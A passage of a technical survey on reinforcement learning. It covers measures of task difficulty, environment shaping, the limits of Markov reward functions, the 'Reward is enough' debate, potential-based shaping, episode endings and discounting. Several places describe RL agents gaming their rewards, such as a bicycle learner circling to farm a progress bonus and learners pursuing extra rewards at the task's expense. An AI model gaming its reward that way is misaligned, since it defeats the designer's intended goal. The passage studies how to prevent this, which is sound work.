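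In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) later found that both measures misjudged task difficulty. They used simulated arms that had to reach a target, because roboticists already know how these problems compare. For example, a two-joint arm is harder to control than a one-joint arm of the same length. They trained a standard algorithm, SAC, on three arms, each with a dense reward for getting closer and, separately, with a sparse reward for arriving. SAC's learning curves matched the expected order, but policy information capacity ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest of the three under the dense reward. The variant rated that arm as easier with the sparse reward than with the dense one, although SAC on its own could not solve the sparse version.

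Nkhumise and colleagues suspect the random networks are the cause. When good policies are rare, almost every policy in a random sample is bad, and the differences among them may have little to do with how a learner would improve. Six arm problems are too few to show how often this happens, but they are enough to show that the measures can't safely replace training.

### What the learner observes

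An MDP does not specify how its states look to the learner. In a traffic game, the learner could receive the position of every car as a list of coordinates or as a picture. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on both forms in variations of four games. DQN had higher regret with pictures in a simple grid, but higher regret with coordinates in versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states.

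They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the gaps between actions and the effective horizon together. Even with the game and the form of observation added, the statistical model explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models for each form of observation explained about 60% for coordinates and 30% for pictures. Models of a single game explained between 42% and 96%, but different measures mattered in different games.

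These results show that difficulty depends on the match between the observations and the learner's network as well as on the MDP. They do not contradict the high correlations for the effective horizon, because Laidlaw and colleagues ranked a large set of benchmarks without varying how the same state appeared, while Conserva and colleagues varied it in a small set.

### Learning without resets

Other researchers have kept the algorithm fixed and changed the environment. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues studied learners that are never reset (*Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). In most benchmarks, the software returns the learner to a starting state after each run, but a household robot that gets stuck in a corner stays there until it frees itself or somebody moves it.

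The researchers designed four gridworld tasks and took a fifth from an existing toolkit. In one, the learner has to collect lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, and it receives a reward only for a finished salad. The researchers varied only the training environment, keeping the algorithm and network the same. They trained each version ten times and tested the learners in 100 unaltered environments. In some versions, ingredients appeared at random places during training, a property they call dynamism.

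| Training environment for the salad task | Test environments solved |
|---|---|
| Static, no resets | 0% |
| Static, with resets | 12% |
| Dynamic, no resets | 70% |
| Dynamic, with resets | 95% |

The learner in the static environment without resets got stuck in corners and in areas with no food. In the dynamic environment, new ingredients exposed it to a wider range of situations before it had learned to seek them out. Too much change was harmful, though, since a probability of 0.5 per step worked less well than 0.1. Part of the benefit in the salad task may also come from a larger food supply, because ingredients grow more often in the dynamic version.

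The result counts against using the diameter as a measure of difficulty. More randomness can increase an environment's diameter, since even the best policy for reaching a state may take longer. But a learner that has just started has no such policy, and it benefits when the environment changes around it. The diameter does not measure this benefit.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also tested environment shaping that changes only the starting conditions or the way the world behaves during training. In a hunting task, some deer walked toward the learner at first. Once it had eaten them, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder by itself. On all the tasks, learners trained with this shaping did better in the original environment than learners given extra rewards for intermediate steps. Some of the learners given extra rewards had learned to pursue them in ways that hurt their performance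 on the task.

### Shaping a robot's environment

The broader shaping that Park and colleagues studied affected their other two robots differently from the humanoid. A robot hand that had to turn an object scored 38,777 with all the shaping. Raw motor commands reduced its score to 21,530, and the simulator's entire raw state reduced it to 2,114. The hand scored 0 when every run started from the same position, and also when runs continued after it dropped the object. A four-legged robot, whose best possible score was near zero, scored −45 with all the shaping. Raw observations, raw motor commands or a sparse reward each lowered its score below −2,400. Starting every run from the same position improved its score to −17. Removing early endings left the score almost unchanged at −43, although Park and colleagues write that early endings help all three robots.

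Each choice adds some human knowledge. A shaped action might be a target angle for a joint, which a conventional controller turns into motor force, so the learner doesn't have to learn how to hold a joint still. Shaped observations might include the robot's velocity along its body's axes instead of its raw coordinates in the simulator. Engineers also create useful starting states, for example by dropping a simulated humanoid from a height so that it learns to get up from many different positions.

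A designer also can't always improve these choices one at a time. Park and colleagues started with unshaped environments and switched one component at a time to the human designers' choice, keeping whatever helped. The search got stuck at inferior combinations that could be improved only by changing at least two components at once. Automated design had the same difficulty when they used Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, to design parts of the four-legged robot's environment over five rounds of 16 attempts. People's designs scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 with only the observations and 0.982 with only the actions, but 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together. When the system had to design all three, its language model, GPT-4, failed to produce working code.

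Researchers have since automated more of this work. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) still calls environment design underexplored. It found only one earlier algorithm for choosing observations automatically, and set out to automate the other choices too, for learners that manage power grids. *ENPIRE* (2026) applies coding agents to real robots. Given a task specification, the agents write programs that put the robot and its objects back in place after each attempt, using existing software to find objects, track their positions and plan movements without collisions. Automatic resets remove one of the main reasons for training in simulation, where resetting takes no effort.

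Designers of environments for language models also need to control difficulty, but they mostly use practical indicators. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), some count the steps, tools or calls to other software that a task requires. Others measure how well people or strong models perform, and one benchmark keeps only games in which some trained players beat others often enough. The survey warns against simply making tasks longer, because a useful set of tasks must be solvable and must separate strong agents from weak ones. Difficulty ratings based on a model's performance also go out of date when better models appear.

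### Easy to solve, but possibly wrong

All these measures start from an MDP that already has a reward. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they measure how easy a reward is to optimize, and that a designer also has to choose one that reflects true success. The experiments on environment shaping score every policy in an environment without the shaping, which can reveal that the shaped training environment taught the wrong behavior. But that score also comes from a reward or success criterion that somebody had to choose.

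A specification can become easier to learn by conveying less. If every step of a fixed-length run earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so the effective horizon is 1 and the learner needs no experience. But Alice has not conveyed any task to Bob. More realistic specifications raise the same problem. Alice could calculate exactly how hard the four-square grid is to solve with each possible penalty for the fire and still not know which penalty matches how bad she thinks the fire is.

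## What a reward function can and cannot express

### The case for reward

Simple rewards have produced complicated behavior, which is the best practical argument for the reward hypothesis. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by trial and error, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had written separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. Without these, AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defense, as Silver, Singh and colleagues point out in *Reward is enough* (2021). AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi by the same method.

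Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis is that reward can express any goal. *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and co-authors including Sutton, proposes further that pursuing even one simple goal in a complicated enough world would produce most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a learner that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. This second hypothesis could be true even if some goals had no reward function, and the paper treats it as separate from the first.

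"Reward is enough" (Silver et al.) argues that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It adds that people can supply the number themselves, so even "I'll know it when I see it" can serve as a goal. It regards learning with several objectives or with an aversion to risk as special cases that a solution to the general problem would also solve.

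A short proof shows that a reward function can express any task that consists of following one particular policy. Suppose Alice wants Bob to follow such a policy. She can give him a reward of 1 whenever he takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the policy has a value of 10, and any policy that ever departs from it has a lower value. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the question "rather trivial" for this reason. The proof has little practical use, because Alice has to know the right action in every state before she can write the reward. The harder cases are tasks that involve more than one policy.

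### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues give an exact test for each of the three kinds of task that Alice can choose. If she names a set of acceptable policies, a reward function expresses the task when those policies all have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

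If Alice ranks policies, their values must agree with every comparison she made. If she ranks trajectories of a fixed length, their returns must agree with her ranking.

### An example with no reward function

The central counterexample uses only two states and two actions. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and moves back and forth between them, playing song 1 or song 2 in each. Alice wants different songs in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes where. If "12" means song 1 on the left and song 2 on the right, the acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or".

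Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two songs in the left room, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards in the right room. The robot visits the rooms on the same schedule whatever it plays, so a policy that plays song i on the left and song j on the right has the value

$$V(ij) = \frac{L_i + \gamma R_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The two acceptable policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

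$$V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)$$

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair's values would have the larger sum, and no choice of rewards can make that happen. The same argument applies to trajectories that visit each room once, and Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or where the actions lead doesn't help.

The looser and strict tests give different results when Alice objects only to having song 2 in both rooms. Giving song 2 a lower reward than song 1 in each room ranks policy 22 last, which satisfies the looser test. The strict test also requires 11, 12 and 21 to have equal values. But if 11 and 12 are equal, the song in the right room doesn't affect the value, and if 11 and 21 are equal, neither does the song in the left room. Policy 22 then has the same value as the others.

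For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the more familiar task "always move in the same direction" in a gridworld where the state is the learner's position. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. To separate these from all other policies, a reward would have to make the best action in one square depend on the action the policy takes in another.

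Abel and colleagues also describe a less troubling failure. Alice may care which song the robot would play in a room it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same rewards, so they have the same value under any reward function.

Abel and colleagues conclude from the two-room example that, for each of the three kinds of task, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward function that expresses the task. Abel and Ho later restated the theorem informally as the stronger claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function expresses. The original proof does not establish this, and the claim is false for an environment with one state. A policy there is a choice of one action, so Alice can assign a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the others.

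### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or proves that there isn't one. It relies on a second way to calculate value. For each state s and action a, let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. The value of the policy is then

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

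The visit counts ρ depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so the algorithm can calculate them first. Each requirement, such as "this policy must beat that one", then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm solves these inequalities with linear programming, a standard method.

The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their unacceptable neighbors, where a neighbor is a policy that differs in exactly one state. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million policies, but each acceptable policy has only 30 neighbors. These comparisons are enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved step by step into the best policy, changing its action in one state at a time. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these improvements must pass through an unacceptable neighbor of an acceptable policy. If every acceptable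 policy beats all of these neighbors, it also beats the unacceptable policies that lead to them.

The program searches for rewards that maximize the gap in value, ε, between the acceptable policies and their neighbors. In the two-room example, the neighbors of 12 and 21 are 11 and 22, so the program requires V(12) = V(21), V(12) ≥ V(11) + ε and V(12) ≥ V(22) + ε. Adding the two inequalities and using the earlier equation gives ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

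The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any number. If Alice has to choose each reward from a short list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Most of their environments had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, as well as the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies each, and counted how many a reward function could express.

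In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one. The clearest trend was that sets of very different policies were harder to express, as the two-room example would suggest. The counterexample is therefore not a rare accident, but the experiment doesn't show how often a designer will run into one, because people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

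### One task in several environments

A task can have a reward function that works in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both. In Abel and colleagues' example, a learner starts in a hallway and lands at random in room 1 or room 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the learner in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other. In the second, these effects are swapped. Alice wants the learner to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2.

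In the first building, this policy takes the learner to room 1 and keeps it there, so Alice can give a reward of 1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2. In the second building, the same policy keeps the learner in room 2, so she needs the opposite rewards, and no single assignment of rewards to rooms works in both buildings.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action. In their example, Alice could avoid the problem by directly rewarding the right action in each room. But that solution fails for some rankings of policies. Suppose the learner lands in room 1 with probability 0.9 in the first building and 0.1 in the second, makes one choice, and then stops. Alice ranks the policy that is right in both rooms first, the two that are right in only one room equal second,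 and the one that is wrong in both last.

Let x be the extra reward for the right choice in room 1 and y the extra reward in room 2. The tie requires 0.9x = 0.1y in the first building, which x = 1 and y = 9 satisfy. In the second building it requires 0.1x = 0.9y. Only x = y = 0 satisfies both equations, and then all four policies are equally good.

Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will face. If she has a list of possible environments, the algorithm can look for one reward function that satisfies the inequalities from all of them. A designer who trains a robot in simulation and then releases it into people's homes doesn't have a complete list.

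### The five axioms

The two-room example shows that the reward hypothesis fails for some preferences, but not which preferences it holds for. Bowling and colleagues identify those preferences with five axioms. They define a goal independently of any environment, as a preference over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, Alice always prefers the distribution of histories it has produced so far to the other policy's. They also let the discount vary from step to step.

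Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty. *Completeness* requires that Alice can compare any two gambles. A judge who cannot compare a just sentence with a merciful one violates this axiom, but one who considers them equally good does not. *Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring the fast route to the scenic one, the scenic one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the fast one.

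*Independence* requires that a preference for A over B stay the same when both are mixed with an equal chance of some third outcome. A limit on the average use of a resource can violate this. Suppose a company wants its delivery van to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of fuel a day on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 8 but uses 12, so the company prefers A. If a coin toss keeps the van in the garage on half of all days, plan A earns 2.5 on average and uses 5 units, and plan B earns 4 and uses 6. Both are now within the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why constrained MDPs, which maximize one reward while limiting the total of another, don't fit the hypothesis.

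*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A strict order of priorities violates this axiom. Suppose Alice wants as few injuries as possible and uses speed only to break ties. Let A be a quick trip without injuries, B a slow trip without injuries and C a trip with an injury. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, because any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

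Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose Alice adds the same step t to the beginning of two histories. The axiom allows this to shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, and the factor has to be the same for every pair of histories. If u is the utility of a history, meaning a number that reflects Alice's preferences, this amounts to

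$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

where t·A is history A with step t in front. An earlier step can make the difference between two continuations less important, but it can't reverse it. The two-room task breaks this rule. After song 1 on the left, Alice prefers song 2 on the right, and after song 2 on the left she prefers song 1. So does anyone who wants exactly one cup of coffee, since coffee is better than no coffee only for someone who hasn't had any.

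The main theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount that can vary from step to step represent it. The proof is short. The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, with the empty history at 0. Let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Putting the empty history in place of B in the equation above gives

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

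Applying this one step at a time turns the utility of a long history into a discounted sum of rewards. The last step of the proof is to check that every such sum satisfies the axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean.

The theorem also shows that the fifth axiom lets Alice calculate Bob's reward from the latest step alone. With only the first four axioms, she can still reward him at each step with the change in utility, and these rewards add up correctly, but each one may depend on everything that has happened so far.

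People often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as decades of psychological experiments have shown. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave while pursuing a goal is separate from how they express it. This is a fair answer for a designer who has thought her preferences through, but it is less convincing when the reward comes from people's quick judgments, because those judgments are also behavior.

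### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three common types of task. They require a reward function to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, including random ones, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy.

When a task has several objectives, each with its own reward, policies can be ranked by a rule that combines the objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. This excludes giving some objectives strict priority over others, maximizing whichever objective is lowest, counting how many objectives reach a target, and maximizing one objective once another has reached a target. The only exceptions are degenerate cases. For example, if the same objective is always the lowest, maximizing the lowest objective just means maximizing that one.

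A pet feeder fills either the cat's bowl or the dog's every hour. With γ = 0.9, always feeding the cat gives the cat a discounted total of 10 meals and the dog 0. Always feeding the dog does the reverse. Tossing a coin every hour gives each animal 5 on average. An owner who wants the hungrier animal to do as well as possible prefers the coin. But if the reward is c for feeding the cat and d for feeding the dog, the three policies have values of 10c, 10d and 5c + 5d. The coin's value is the average of the other two, so no choice of c and d makes it higher than both.

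The second type of task involves risk. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent this caution as maximizing a function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another Markov reward's return.

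The fifth axiom helps explain this result. Suppose a person who maximizes the expected square root of total wealth has to choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. With no savings, the person takes the certain 4, because its expected square root is 2 and the gamble's is about 1.6. With savings of 100 from earlier gains, the figures are about 10.20 and 10.24, so the person prefers the gamble even though the two continuations are the same.

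However, if Alice knows the environment and every outcome leads to its own final state, she can give a reward at the end equal to the square root of the total. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that rewards can represent attitudes to risk in some environments, but Skalse and Abate show that nobody can do this by transforming a reward function without taking the environment into account.

Some tasks, called modal tasks, concern what a learner could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which the learner can obey without ever going back. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a storeroom. It has broken the rule if the door locks behind it, but not if the door stays open. A reward function would therefore have to penalize the same state in a building where the door locks and not in one where it stays open.

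For any one environment, Alice can list the states with no way back and penalize them. Skalse and Abate object that making this list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when the point of reinforcement learning is to let the learner discover it. They also prove that if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward function works in all environments.

None of these results means that the tasks are impossible to learn. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priorities, cost limits, risk and some modal tasks. These algorithms take a different kind of specification as input. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 kinds of specification.

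### The reply to "Reward is enough"

The most detailed reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), accepts that intelligence involves maximizing reward but argues that the reward should have several components, one for each objective, rather than being a single number. It reverses the argument about generality by pointing out that a single reward is the special case with one component, so an algorithm that handles several components also handles one, but not vice versa.

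They also argue that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose one delivery route serves 10 homes in the north of a town and none in the south, a second does the opposite, and a third serves 4 in each. Whatever positive weights Alice gives the two areas, one of the first two routes has the highest weighted total. She could add a reward bonus for the third route directly, but she would first have to work out for herself that she wants it.

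Another argument against a single reward comes from biology. An animal values food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty, so the relative importance of these objectives keeps changing. This argument is weaker, because a Markov reward can change with hunger if hunger is part of the state.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They also accept that a learner with a single reward might develop several internal objectives, much as evolution produced animals with many drives while optimizing only reproductive success. But they consider it more practical for designers to build in the objectives from the start.

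Their main concern is safety. The pebble collector reminds them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. With separate objectives, they argue, engineers can see which trade-off a system made, correct it without starting again, and let the system defer to a person when it is unsure about a trade-off. These features are useful, but they don't ensure that the objectives are right. A designer can leave an objective out of a list as easily as out of a sum, and someone still has to decide how to trade one component against another.

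Other critics objected to reward as an explanation of intelligence, so their objections would stand even if every goal had a reward function. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis too vague to mean much, and Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traced it to behaviorism and to economists' view of people as maximizing gain.

### What a richer state can repair

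Defenders of reward have a good answer to the two-room example. If the state includes the song that the robot played on the left, Alice can give a reward of 1 for a different song on the right. The state can likewise record the learner's first direction in a gridworld, or which bowl the pet feeder filled last. For the cautious investor, the state can include the total so far. At each step, Alice then gives a reward equal to the increase in the total's square root. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

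Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer, Alice, observe more than the learner does. Her preferences then have to satisfy the fifth axiom only in terms of her richer observations.

Adding a memory of past moves to the state increases the number of states. Recording the agent's first direction makes a gridworld about four times as large, which is manageable. Recording ten moves with four choices each produces about a million histories, and every further move multiplies that number by four. A learner that treats each history as a separate state has to gather experience in all of them. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on the whole history.

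Alice also has to decide whether to share the record with Bob. If she doesn't, the reward for playing song 1 on the right depends on something Bob can't see, but standard algorithms assume the state contains everything relevant. If she shares it, Bob has more to learn.

No amount of memory helps with preferences that break the other axioms. The fuel limit still violates independence, and the strict priority on safety still violates continuity. A complete record of where the warehouse robot went also can't show whether a door it never tried was locked.

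Alice can sometimes approximate her strict priority well enough with a large penalty. If she knows that the non-random policies in an environment never differ by more than 60 minutes in average travel time, and that any difference in their chance of causing an injury is at least 1 in 1,000, then a penalty equivalent to more than 60,000 minutes per injury ranks these policies exactly as her strict priority does. But a policy that acts partly at random might save 30 minutes and cause an injury once in a million trips. A penalty of 61,000 minutes adds only 0.061 minutes to its average penalized travel time, so the reward ranks it above a slower policy that never hurts anyone. The best policy is still the one Alice wants, but a learner that doesn't reach it may end up with a policy she would have rejected.

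## Which changes to a reward, discount or ending change the task

Designers often revise a specification to make learning easier. They add a bonus for progress, lower the discount factor to stabilize training, or stop runs early to save computing time. Only some of these revisions change Alice's task.

A reward function defines the task by ranking policies, and it guides Bob by giving him feedback at each step. Reward shaping should affect only the guidance. Bob trains on the task reward R plus a shaping reward F, and Alice judges the result by R alone. But Knox observes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that most specifications contain a single reward function with the shaping mixed in. Knox recommends writing two separate functions and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, Bob is learning to collect F at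 the expense of R.

### Rewards for progress

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how a reward added to speed up learning can change the best behavior. A learner on a bicycle has to reach the end of a road. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. A learner that repeats this forever collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

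This happened when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal.

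### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without this problem in 1999. Alice gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that she thinks are closer to success. She then adds the shaping reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential on the road rises by 3 with each square. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 from the reward for a move back, so going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2.

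The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]$$

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel. Over N steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return. Bob's choices do not affect where he starts, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

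The γ in the formula matters. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Bob moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. The formula gives him 2.7 and then −3, which is worth −2.7 after discounting, so he gains nothing. If Alice leaves γ out of the formula, he gets 3 and then −2.7 after discounting, so he makes a small profit on each loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to be safe whatever the transition probabilities are (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). People sometimes overstate this result, but a designer who knows the environment may still find other safe additions.

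Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing a learner's initial value estimates. Many learners keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state, usually starting at zero. A learner that starts with Φ(s) in the table makes the same updates as one that starts with zeros and receives the shaping rewards. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks.

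The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. It gives the best action in any state an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so Bob only needs to look one step ahead. Alice would have to solve the task to know these values, but she can approximate them. For a gridworld where 80% of moves succeed and each move gives a reward of −1, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

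Shaping would not change the effective horizon if the potential were zero at the end of each run, because GORP compares total returns and shaping changes all of them by the same amount. An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still benefit.

Potential-based shaping may have only a small benefit in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, its results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards, which saves a designer some tuning.

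The potential can even change during training, provided that the value used on arriving in a state is also used on leaving it. Software that stores and reuses old steps can break this rule. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms no longer cancel if the software updates the potential for the arrival but keeps the old one for the departure.

### Where a run ends

When a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total reward, and Bob's choices can change it because they affect where he stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one move away. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Ignoring the starting state's potential, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first state therefore has the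 higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is lower.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, so the last step subtracts the credit that Bob built up on the way. A time limit can stop a run in any state, so the same state may need a potential of zero when the run stops there and its usual potential when the run continues.

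*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If the only task reward is at the goal, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came, so a method that judges whole runs gets no guidance from those runs. The paper therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end, although this can change which policy is best.

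A time limit may also be a convenience for training and not part of the task. In that case, Knox advises adding the discounted estimated value of the state where the run stopped. Otherwise, a walking robot whose runs last 1,000 steps would learn as if nothing after step 1,000 mattered, and might throw itself forward at the end.

The effect of a per-step penalty also depends on what ends the run. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the goal is 30 steps away, but a pit one step away ends the run with a further penalty of 10. Without discounting, the route to the goal returns −30 and the pit returns −11, so the best policy is to step into the pit. Alice has to raise the pit's extra penalty above 29 to make the goal the better choice.

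Adding the same amount to every reward changes this task too:

| Added to every reward | Walk to the goal | Step into the pit | Wander forever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −11 | −∞ | The pit |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | The goal and wandering tie |
| 2 | 30 | −9 | +∞ | Wandering |

If every run lasted exactly 100 steps, adding 2 to every reward would raise every return by 200 and leave their ranking unchanged. Knox gives the general condition: a constant shift doesn't change the task if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. The shaping formula explains why. When γ is below 1, adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). This potential isn't zero where a run stops, so it violates Grześ's condition whenever Bob can affect the length of the run.

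### The discount factor

The choice between a reward of 1 after 1 step and a reward of 10 after 20 steps depends on γ. Because the larger reward arrives 19 steps later, the two are equally good when 10γ¹⁹ = 1, or when γ is about 0.886. The later reward is worth 0.46 times as much as the earlier one when γ is 0.85, and 1.35 times as much when γ is 0.9.

Knox gives an example in which the choice repeats forever. One loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The second gives twice as much reward per round, but the first has the higher value whenever γ is below 0.5.

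Discounting can also hide a badly chosen penalty. In the example with the pit, a γ of 0.9 raises the return for walking to the goal from −30 to about −9.6, while the pit still returns −11. Walking to the goal is better than the pit at any γ below about 0.916. But wandering forever returns −10 at a γ of 0.9, so Bob gains only 0.4 by reaching the goal.

A discount factor is easier to judge as a length of time. Programs that learn to drive often take ten steps a second. Knox calculates when a reward falls to a tenth of its full value at that speed:

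| γ | Time until a reward keeps 10% of its value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | Nearly 4 minutes |

With γ at 0.99, a collision one minute ahead counts about 0.25% as much as an immediate one. These times also depend on the length of a step. If an engineer changes the simulator to run at twenty steps a second and leaves γ at 0.99, the 23 seconds become about 11.5, even though nobody meant to make the car more short-sighted.

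Like reward, the discount has two roles. Knox distinguishes the discount that defines the task from the one that an algorithm uses while learning. The algorithm's discount is often set lower to make training more stable, but the algorithm then optimizes something further from the task. Castro observes that Atari researchers train with a discount but report undiscounted scores, which fits this distinction.

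Knox recommends not discounting tasks whose runs end, partly because people don't seem to judge outcomes by exponential discounting. Removing the discount makes returns easier to interpret, but it does not make a reward function correct, since going into the pit was the best policy even without discounting.

### Separating the objective from the environment

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) moves discounting and endings out of the environment and into the objective. The objective consists of a set of policies to consider, a reward function, a discount γ(s,a,s′) for every transition, and an "interest" function that sets how much each state matters. In the same office, one robot may have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room, and each objective can have its own ending.

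The return multiplies together the discounts along the way:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma_1 R_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 R_3 + \gamma_1\gamma_2\gamma_3 R_4 + \cdots$$

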